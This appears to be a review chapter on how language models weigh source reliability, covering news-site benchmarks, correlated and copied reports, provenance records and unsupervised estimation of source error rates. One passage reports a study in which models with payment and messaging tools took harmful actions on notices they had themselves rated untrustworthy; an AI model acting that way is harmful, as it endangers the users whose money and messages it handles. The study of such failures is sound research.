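Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested real news sites with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. It contains 4,248 questions with numerical answers: 1,000 each from collections of trivia, numerical common sense, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics, and 248 real search queries whose answers the researchers looked up. The survey and World Bank questions are so specific (for example, what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973) that models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

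The researchers chose 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, to separate the effects of popularity and reliability. Each site's reliability score combines several sets of published ratings. Its popularity score is based on PageRank, which counts the links a site receives and gives more weight to links from important sites.

In each trial, a model first answers a question. The researchers then tell it that a certain site gave a different figure and ask what it thinks now. That figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. For example, Africa has 54 countries. If the model first says 50, accepting a claim of 54 would reduce its error from 4 to 0, an improvement of 4. Accepting a claim of 27 would increase its error from 4 to 27, an improvement of −23.

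Source discernment is the correlation between how much a model changes its answer and how reliable the site is. Truth discernment is the correlation between how much the model changes its answer and how much the site's claim would improve it. Both are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A third measure is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps when a site contradicts them.

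Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change barely correlated with a source's reliability (about 0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (about 0.07).

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
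| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |

Newer models were better at recognising true claims but not at weighing sources. Source discernment rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell with GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice implausible claims, but that a model can know which sites are reliable only if its training covered them. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, is from 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

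The correlation of 0.03 probably understates how much models respond to reliability, because it pools questions on very different scales. An answer in the millions can change by far more than a percentage, whatever the source. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing pairs of sites on the same question with the same distortion. Models changed their answer more for the more reliable site 51–52% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance, so the effect is small on either measure.

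Another possible explanation is that models reasonably ignored hearsay, since they had only a user's word for what a site had published. The researchers checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by presenting the claim as something the model had found in its own web search. This didn't significantly change their source discernment.

Models also lost no accuracy in this design by ignoring the site's name. The researchers assigned the distortions regardless of the site, so reliable sites gave false figures as often as unreliable ones. Learn2Discern therefore tests whether models follow a rule that would help them outside the experiment, which is to change their answers more for more reliable sources. In a survey of 299 US chatbot users, more than 90% agreed that chatbots should do this.

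### Rating a source and acting on the rating

A model can fail to weigh sources by their reliability because it rates them inaccurately or because it doesn't act on its ratings. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 and then change their answers more for more reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published ratings, so they were informative but wrong for many sites. How much the models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.089 with the published ratings, but 0.46 with their own.

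Even an ideal reasoner would score below the maximum of 1, because the right change also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer and how sure the model was. The researchers are therefore too strict when they conclude, from 0.46 being far below 1, that the models also failed to apply their own ratings. However, the models gave each rating after seeing the claim. A model that found a claim implausible might have rated the site lower for that reason, which would raise the 0.46 without showing that the model used prior knowledge about the site.

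The rating prompt improved source discernment, and three other prompts had more mixed effects. Step-by-step reasoning improved two truth-related measures. Asking models to check whether their first answer was correct helped them keep more correct answers. Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but made models change their answers too much. They gave up more correct answers, so truth discernment fell.

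Later experiments found the same gap between how models judge a source and how they act. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how trustworthy false notices were, then gave them tools for making payments and sending messages. When the models had rated a notice untrustworthy, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

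Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models four conflicting estimates, one of them backed by statistics that were impossible for the sample described. In one of three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when it reviewed that source alone. When it saw all four sources together, it gave impossible statistics a weight of 0.67 and valid ones 0.68, on a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following this one). A checklist that named the exact errors to look for lowered the weights to 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism because Opus also trusted valid statistics less, but the checklist helped it tell the two apart.

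The newest models vary widely in how much they use a source's record. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagree, along with how each source's earlier reports had turned out. It asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report to believe. It then swapped the two records. The last column of the table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose a given report after the swap.

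| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

GPT-6 Sol always sided with the better record, so not all language models fail to act on known reliability. A low number also doesn't always mean that a model ignored the evidence. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points depending on whether reports were independent. Giving two older 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a principle for weighing evidence, on top of an organised record of it, increased the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points.

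These models had each source's record in the prompt, whereas those in Learn2Discern had to recall what they knew about a site. But models don't always make good use of reliability information, even when it is in the prompt. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models followed the date of the evidence more consistently than explicit information about its reliability, and the small models that Guo and colleagues tested barely adjusted to a stated accuracy.

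### Preferences between conflicting sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found much clearer preferences by comparing different types of source. They created 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, with both versions equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media account or private person, and presented every pair in both orders to 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They then measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

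Eleven of the models preferred government and newspaper sources to private persons and social media accounts. The overall ranking put government first and newspapers second. All the models tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The strength of these preferences depended on the competing table's source. With Gemma 3 4B, attributing one table to a government agency raised the probability of that table's answer by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other came from a social media account. Starting from 50%, these shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3.9 and 1.15. The correct ratios can't be determined, because the agencies and accounts are fictional and have no error rates.

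When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually favored the same source as they did when answering questions, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, however, the two preferences were opposite. This again suggests that an agent's rating of a source does not reliably predict how it will use that source.

When a social media account's table appeared twice, all the models reversed their ranking and favoured it over a single table from a government agency, although the copy added no evidence. Naming two accounts above a single copy of the table had little effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repetition, and also prompted it to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up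 to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

### Authority and popularity

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether models can recognise an authoritative source. The benchmark includes 10,000 web domains with PageRank scores from 0 to 9, and 22,000 basketball players, films and songs scored by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. Five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters rated the items one at a time, in pairs or in lists.

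Qwen3-32B did best on web domains, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when it scored them in pairs. The best correlations for other categories were about 0.9 for films and basketball players and about 0.5 for songs. Showing models a web page's text as well as its address often made their ratings worse. For example, when Qwen3-32B scored lists of ten domains, adding the text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63.

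AuthorityBench measures authority with PageRank, which Learn2Discern uses as a measure of popularity. A high score on AuthorityBench could therefore reflect the same attention to popularity that Ashkinaze and colleagues criticise. Some of the errors AuthorityBench records may also be correct judgments. Qwen3-14B rated government domains about 3.3 points above their PageRank on average, and Yao and colleagues think the model was right, because a local government office can be the definitive source on its own affairs even if few sites link to it. They are more critical of high ratings for well-known social media sites, which publish unchecked material.

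The last part of the benchmark tests whether these ratings improve answers. It has 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages from a deliberate mix of sites. With all ten pages, Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 76.7% when it rated the sites from their addresses alone and then read only the page from the highest-rated site. Choosing the most relevant page instead reduced accuracy to 51.7%. Keeping only the most authoritative page raised accuracy for all five models, by 6 to 18 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller on questions that attract less misinformation.

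### Why the benchmarks disagree

All three benchmarks suggest that models respond to a source's popularity and can at least partly identify which sources people consider credible. The benchmarks differ on whether this perceived credibility affects the answer. Learn2Discern found almost no effect of reliability, Schuster and colleagues found consistent preferences, and AuthorityBench found large gains in accuracy.

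Part of the difference comes from the sources. A government agency and an anonymous account are easy to tell apart by name. Learn2Discern compares news sites, and a model has to know something about a specific site to judge whether it is careful or careless. *Whose Facts Win?* groups all its invented newspapers into one type, so its main ranking can't show whether models distinguish careful newspapers from careless ones.

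The tasks also differ. In Learn2Discern, a model already has an answer and must decide how far to move towards a single claim. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts that the model had no prior knowledge of, so the source was one of the few things it could base an answer on. They also measured small changes in probability, while Learn2Discern records only the model's final number.

In AuthorityBench, a program removes the low-rated pages before the model answers, so the ratings take effect without the model having to act on them. This is a crude form of discounting, in which each page counts fully or not at all. The training method NOVA teaches models to fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict. Liu and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that models often can't tell which source is correct. However, the AuthorityBench results suggest that a site's address often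 carries enough information to do better than treating all the pages alike.

### Reliability that varies by subject

A single score for each source can mislead an agent even if the score is accurate on average. Suppose a site is right 95% of the time about politics and 50% of the time about chemistry, and two thirds of its claims concern politics. It is right 80% of the time overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. In the toxicity example, using that ratio after the classifier's result would raise the probability of toxicity from 33% to 67%. But on chemistry the site is no better than a coin toss, so the probability should stay at 33%.

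None of the three benchmarks adequately measures whether models account for how a source's reliability varies by subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a site about drugs is more credible on drugs than on films, but that nobody has large-scale ratings for each combination of source and subject. They used news sites, which cover many subjects, to reduce the problem. Yao and colleagues concede that a respected academic blog may have a lower PageRank than a news aggregator and still be the better authority on its topic. Schuster and colleagues varied a related feature, whether a newspaper came from the same place as the thing it described, and found that most models slightly preferred the local paper.

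Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far a good record carries over to other subjects. Six models read a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10, then estimated how likely various claims were when one villager or the other endorsed them. The models rated new river forecasts 15 to 41 percentage points more likely when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the other did. For claims about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a fever, the gap was still 18 to 30 points in five of the models. For claims about spiritual causes of the same events, it was at most 6 points.

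Low starting probabilities explain only part of that drop. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the spiritual claims a probability of 3.7% when nobody endorsed them. If a record of 18 out of 20 applied fully to such claims, its likelihood ratio of 9 would raise this to about 26%, but the model's probability differed by only 0.3 points depending on which of the two villagers endorsed the claim. Most of the models therefore treated forecasting skill as evidence about some subjects and not others. The experiment can't show whether they chose the right subjects, because it never reveals the true causes. An agent needs to make finer distinctions, such as how far a site's record on drugs applies to industrial chemicals.

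### Confidence in the final answer

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about calibration. Learn2Discern requires a number but no confidence, AuthorityBench counts correct answers, and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?* have no correct version to check a probability against. An agent that always chose the better source could still be far too confident in it.

Some studies measure confidence. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that correct documents improved the calibration of six open models on biomedical questions, while incorrect ones made it much worse. Reversing the order of a correct and a contradictory document changed both the models' answers and their confidence. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models followed wrong answers more often when the endorser had more expertise, and were also more confident in those errors.

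An agent that is more confident in a wrong answer because an expert endorsed it isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a source is right in 95 of 100 cases and an agent always follows it with 95% confidence. The agent is calibrated, but an experiment that used only the five errors would find 95% confidence and no correct answers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own design. It randomizes whether an endorsement is right, so it measures sensitivity to the source's label rather than calibrated learning about the source. To test calibration, researchers would have to let each source be wrong as often as it is in ordinary use.

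## Are the reports independent? Provenance and double counting

An agent needs to know how many independent pieces of evidence it has, as well as how reliable its sources are. Suppose toxic and harmless compounds are equally common, and a website that is right 80% of the time lists a compound as toxic. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability of toxicity is 80%. Two other websites then copy the entry. If the agent treats the three entries as independent, it multiplies the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and reports 98.5%. The probability should still be 80%, because the copies add no new observations.

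A moderate error in the reliability figure does much less harm than counting the entry three times. If the website were right 75% or 85% of the time, a confidence of 80% would be off by 5 points, which adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The triple counting adds 0.034, about 14 times as much.

### What a second report is worth

A report that repeats an earlier observation without adding a new one is a relay. A second report can also be a new observation from the same source, or one from a different source. Take the source with eight right claims and two wrong ones in past tests, and start from even odds:

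| Evidence that the compound is toxic | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | 3 | 75% |
| The same observation and a relay of it | 3 | 75% |
| Two separate observations from this source | 7.5 | 88% |
| One observation each from two such sources | 9 | 90% |

For the second report here, a new observation matters much more than a new source. But the ratio of 7.5 depends on the assumption that the source's two errors are unrelated once its reliability is fixed. That assumption fails when a laboratory tests the same contaminated sample twice, because the contamination will probably make both results wrong.

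Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such related reports are worth as evidence. In their model, each source has a hidden opinion, which may be wrong, and issues three reports, each of which may misstate that opinion. Each report on its own is right 65% of the time. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth at different correlations between their errors. At a correlation of 1, all three reports are always the same.

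| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n reports are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, however many reports there are, they are worth no more than about 3.3 independent ones. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a design for reusable agent skills, quotes this formula but warns against applying it directly when the correlation is unknown.

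Sources can make the same errors without copying each other. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that larger, more accurate language models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it appears. An agent's model can also share errors with the agent's tools. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's wrong answer more often when they already found that answer plausible.

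Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian controller include a hidden variable for errors shared by messages from the same component, much as Shao and colleagues do for each source. Papamarkou and colleagues also list pooling evidence from shared models or retrieval systems as an open research problem.

### Data incest and covariance intersection

Engineers call this problem data incest in sensor networks, where one station's measurement can return to it through other stations. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) explains it with restaurant reviews. A diner posts a poor rating, which influences a second diner to post another. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts a third.

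Suppose each diner's meal has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "bad restaurant", and the diners share their full beliefs instead of ratings. The second diner's belief then has odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. If the first diner multiplies those odds by 4 for their own meal, they count that meal twice and get 64 to 1, or 98.5%. They can correct this by dividing by 4, since they know what they contributed.

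A third person might receive two beliefs that both include the first diner's meal without seeing the original rating, and would then be unable to tell how much to divide by. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy derive the conditions a communication network must meet for the double counting to be removed exactly. Their method requires somebody to know the network, and an agent reading web pages usually doesn't.

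Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, avoids the need to know how two estimates are related. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, it chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

x = v × [ω x₁/v₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/v₂]

If both variances are 1, treating the estimates as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection gives 1, which is no gain in precision, as *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out. The method never understates the uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as neither input's uncertainty is understated, a condition that *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states. When the estimates are independent, the method overstates the uncertainty.

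The logarithmic pool applies the same weighted average to yes/no reports. It combines two reports of 80% into 80%, although two independent ones would justify 94%. For two agreeing sources, 80% is also the lowest defensible figure if their errors coincide equally often for toxic and harmless compounds. Let x be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The share in which both are right is 0.6 + x, so the likelihood ratio is (0.6 + x)/x. Each source is wrong only 20% of the time, so x can't exceed 0.2 and the ratio is at least 4. If the errors were independent, x would be 0.04 and the ratio 16.

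### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

An agent may be able to infer copying from the data. Suppose two websites list the boiling points of many compounds. Each is right 80% of the time, and a wrong entry is equally likely to be any of ten wrong values. If the sites work independently, they agree on the right value for 64% of compounds and on the same wrong value for only 0.4% (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one site copies the other, those shares are 80% and 20%.

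A shared correct entry therefore favours copying by a ratio of only 1.25, because accurate sites would usually agree without copying. A shared mistake favours it by a ratio of 50, and three shared mistakes by 125,000. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so each shared mistake on one favours copying by a ratio of just 0.2 / 0.04 = 5.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed this approach in 2009 for combining conflicting data from many sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits them with inferring copying from agreement between sources and, in their companion paper, from the sources' update histories. Their method gives less weight to the votes of sources that probably copy. When there is no answer key, it must also estimate the truth to identify which entries are mistakes.

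An agent can account for the probability of copying when it calculates its confidence. Suppose two sources, each right 80% of the time, agree that a compound is toxic, and the agent is 90% sure that one copied the other. The chance of this agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.784 if the compound is toxic and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.184 if it is harmless. The ratio is 4.3, so an agent that started at even odds would be 81% confident that the compound is toxic. If it thought copying was 50% likely, the ratio would be 6 and its confidence would be 86%.

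### Recording where information came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it was produced. The three basic classes in W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes), and agents (people or programs responsible for activities). Links between them show, for example, that a classifier run used a chemical structure and generated the label "toxic". Following the links back from two reports shows whether they depend on the same study.

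Database researchers can calculate a probability from such a record. Huang and colleagues cite Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), who represent how each answer depends on the input records. Suppose a database concludes that a compound is toxic if record A correctly identifies the compound and at least one of studies B and C is right. A has an 80% probability of being right, B and C have 90% each, and all three are independent.

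Each route to the conclusion, A with B or A with C, has a probability of 72%. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − 0.28² = 92%. But both fail if A is wrong, so the correct probability is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) = 79%. The database can use the provenance record to avoid this error.

Recent agent systems keep similar records but mostly use them for other purposes. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV with classes for AI agents, tool calls, prompts and model responses. It demonstrates the extension on a simulated metal 3D printing workflow, in which a language model chooses the settings for each layer and each choice influences the next. A user can trace a faulty decision back to the sensor data and forward to the layers it affected. None of the paper's five example queries calculates a confidence.

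Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on this subject in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They identify six uses for provenance: verification, attribution, debugging, safety enforcement, audit and recovery. Setting the agent's stated confidence isn't among them. They also distinguish links by how they arise. Software can log which document a step used, but a person or model has to judge whether the document supports a claim. A citation the agent wrote itself is the weakest kind of link, because the agent may not have relied on the document it cites.

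Some systems check for independence without turning the result into a probability. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a memory for agents that treats two records as independent only if they share no original source. The memory returns a status for each claim, such as whether the evidence supports it. In 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote, its rules blocked all 19 unsafe claims and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler rule that relied on source tags let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. The cases did not test a language model's use of the rules.

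This definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A study that reports new data but also cites an older study shares a source with it, so the new data don't count under the definition. Two laboratories with separate records would count as independent even if they used the same faulty test. In the toxicity example, the classifier's developers may have trained it on the study that the web page cites, but the log of the agent's run would not show that connection.

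*Consensus Is Not Evidence* (Shao et al., 2026) describes a system that compares the documents behind several reports and adjusts for overlap when it combines the evidence. A program outside the language model makes the adjustment.

### Whether models discount repeated evidence

Models can recognise that two reports come from the same study and still count them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 sets of medical papers that included two reports of the same trial. For each of three sets, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts when asked about the papers' origins, but gave the second report too much credit in all five attempts when asked to weigh the evidence. In later sets, an instruction to group papers by study reduced this error from four attempts in five to none.

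Rewording copies can also make them more convincing to a model. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when it saw three identical reports and 100% when it saw three differently worded ones. Different wording is poor evidence of independent reporting, because rewording a report takes little effort. A note that the reports shared one source reduced Gemini's mistakes, but two locally run models ignored it.

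Stronger models account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when they are given all the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 problems, with six reports from two sources. The prompts included the prior, each report's reliability and source, and the correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to three agreeing reports from one source at every level of correlation. When the reports were certain to be identical, it counted them as about 2.9 independent reports instead of 1.

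A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. This reduced Haiku's average squared error by 0.030 when the reports were certain to be identical, but increased it by 0.030 when their errors were independent. In the independent case, Opus and Sol had been giving the right answer, but they followed the instruction exactly and discarded four of the six reports, which increased their error by 0.044.

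A gentler note worked better for the models that already handled dependence well. It said that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source may add something, and it warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models at any level of correlation, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when the reports were identical.

Agents rarely know the correlation between two web pages. In a further test, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus then matched the exact probability in only 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in only 435. This was expected, because that probability depended on numbers the models no longer had.

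### Training a model to count observations

Huang and colleagues trained models to track the provenance of evidence when updating a probability. They call each distinct observation an evidence root. A report can introduce a root, inherit roots from the reports it cites, or do both. Two sets of reports with the same roots should produce the same probability, even if one set contains more reports that only repeat others.

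The exact answer to a yes/no question follows from the Beta model of reliability. Let π be the prior probability of "yes". For each source s, let a and b be one more than its past numbers of right and wrong measurements, and let y and n be its numbers of distinct "yes" and "no" observations on the current question. Then

posterior log-odds = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σₛ log[ B(a + y, b + n) / B(a + n, b + y) ]

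where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta density equal 1. Relays don't appear in the formula because they change neither y nor n. For the source with eight right claims and two wrong ones, the formula gives the same ratios as before, 3 for one observation and 7.5 for two.

In one example from the study, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior is 65%. Ava has been right eight times and wrong twice, and Ben has been right five times and wrong once. Ava checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it. The formula gives these probabilities for that case and some variations:

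| Reports that the valve is open | Probability |
|---|---|
| One check by Ava | 85% |
| One check by Ava, repeated by Cleo | 85% |
| Two separate checks by Ava | 93% |
| One check each by Ava and Ben | 94% |

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, on the exact probabilities for seven versions of each problem. Their own method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, keeps those targets and adds constraints that link different versions:

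- Adding only relays, or an irrelevant observation, must not change the model's log-odds.
- A new observation must change the log-odds by the Bayesian amount, even when relays come before it.
- Changing the order of the reports must not change the result.

The training loss is L_task + 4 L_invariance + 2 L_update + L_order. The first term measures the error against the exact probabilities, and the others penalise violations of the three constraints, in the order above.

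They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 groups of problems, three times with each method. They then tested the models on problems with new subjects, wording, relay patterns or numbers. The table shows the average results in log-odds, where lower is better. The error on new evidence is the root mean square difference between the model's change and the Bayesian change. Drift, which should be zero, is how far eight relays moved the model's answer.

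| Measure | Model | Ordinary training | With constraints | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on new evidence | Qwen3-4B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Error on new evidence | Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Drift after eight relays | Qwen3-4B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 91% |
| Drift after eight relays | Phi-4-mini | 1.11 | 0.12 | 89% |

A drift of 1.01 raises a probability of 80% to 92%, while a drift of 0.09 raises it to 81%. Huang and colleagues also compared a relay with a new measurement that had the same author and outcome. With ordinary training, the models distinguished between the two only 3% to 7% as much as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 77% to 78% with the constraints. The constrained models therefore did not reduce drift by ignoring all new reports.

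The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Ordinary training used seven versions, none with a relay, while training with constraints used 13, several of them with relays, so part of the new method's advantage may come from the extra examples. In a smaller test on Qwen, the constraint on relays alone kept drift at about 0.10. Adding the constraint on new evidence, with its additional examples, reduced the update error from 0.59 to 0.41.

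The gains were smallest on priors and track records that the models had not seen in training. The error on new evidence fell by only 11% for Qwen and 14% for Phi, and the probabilities became slightly less accurate. The models had learned to ignore relays but had not fully learned the arithmetic. A simple program that read the same prompts calculated every answer exactly, so a controller could do this without training when the provenance is this explicit.

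Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which people repeat an AI's report more often when the AI is more confident. After three rounds without new evidence, the constrained models had drifted much less than the others and responded more accurately to a new observation. The simulation used a fixed rule for how much people trust the AI, so it doesn't show how real users would behave.

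The main limitation of the study is that the prompts always supplied correct provenance. Each report listed the reports it cited and stated whether its author had made a new measurement. Web pages often do neither. An agent that mistakes a relay for a new observation counts the evidence twice, and one that makes the opposite mistake discards evidence. Huang and colleagues also measured the model's preference between "yes" and "no" as its next word, not a confidence that it stated to a user.

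Removing reports that look alike is not a reliable substitute for knowing their origins. In a controlled experiment, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) varied the wording of reports separately from the evidence behind them. A duplicate filter responded strongly to the wording but barely to whether the reports shared a source.

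## Can reliability be estimated without an answer key?

Bayes' rule and the provenance methods need an error rate for every source, but nobody has measured one for most web pages. An agent can use several methods to estimate error rates from which sources agree with each other, without needing any correct answers.

These estimates matter because they can overturn a majority. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A lists a compound as harmless, while B and C list it as toxic. If toxic and harmless compounds are equally common, the odds in favour of A's answer are

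(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

A's answer therefore has a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would reject it.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers and then alternates between two steps:

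1. Estimate each observer's error rates from the current probabilities of the answers.
2. Put those error rates into Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

For toxicity labels, let q be the current probability that a compound is toxic. The first step sets a source's sensitivity to

(sum of q over the compounds it flagged) / (sum of q over all compounds)

and calculates its specificity in the same way from 1 − q. This is an example of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm.

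In a small example, three sources, A, B and C, each label the same 50 compounds as toxic or harmless. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each source is as accurate on toxic compounds as on harmless ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. The table shows how often each source disagreed with the other two, and the probability that A's answer is right.

| Source that disagrees | Compounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
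|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| A | 9 | 31% | 41% | 80% |
| B | 12 | 82% | 78% | 90% |
| C | 12 | 82% | 78% | 90% |

If the majority answers were all correct, A would be right on 41 of the 50 compounds (82%), and B and C on 38 each (76%). With these accuracies, the odds that A is right when B and C both disagree with it are (0.82 / 0.18) × (0.24 / 0.76)² = 0.45, or a probability of 31%.

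A now gets partial credit for those nine compounds, and B and C lose some. The second round puts A's accuracy at 78% and the others' at 70%, which raises the probability that A's answer is right from 31% to 41%. In the sixth round that probability passes 50%, making A's answer the more probable one. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", eventually settles on accuracies of 90% for A and 60% for B and C. Those accuracies would produce these counts on average.

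With three sources, there is also a direct solution. If two sources with accuracies a and b make independent errors, then

2 × (share of compounds on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A agrees with each of B and C on 58% of compounds, while B and C agree on 52%. The left side is therefore 0.16 for each pair that includes A and 0.04 for B and C. This gives (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%.

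Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) use a more general version of this idea in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. They divide the observers into three groups and estimate initial error rates from the relationships between the groups' labels. They then refine these estimates with EM, which can settle on a worse solution if it starts from poor estimates. They prove that, under certain conditions, one round of EM is enough for the error in the estimates to shrink with more data at nearly the fastest rate any method can achieve.

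However, a few different answers can change an estimate from a small table a lot. If B and C had agreed on two more of the 50 compounds, and each still agreed with A on 58% of them, the direct solution would put A's accuracy at 73% instead of 90%.

The equations also have a second solution that fits the labels equally well, in which A is right 10% of the time, B and C are right 40% of the time, and every correct answer is reversed. Ruling it out requires assuming that sources are usually right. Zhang and colleagues assume this only on average within each group, so individual observers can be worse than chance.

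### From observers to websites

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, applied the same circular reasoning to websites. A site is trustworthy if its facts are probably true, and a fact is probably true if trustworthy sites state it. In the method's basic form, a site's trustworthiness t is the average confidence in its facts, and the confidence in a fact is

1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) …

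with one factor for each site that states it. This is the chance that at least one of the sites is right, if each is right or wrong independently. Two sites with a trustworthiness of 60% give a confidence of 84%. On a yes/no question with even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives only 69%, because it takes into account that both sites could have made the same mistake. TruthFinder adjusts its basic formula for conflicting facts and for sites that copy each other.

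In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google estimated the accuracy of 119 million web pages from 2.8 billion facts that sixteen programs had extracted. The programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the researchers had to separate false statements on a page from true statements that a program had misread.

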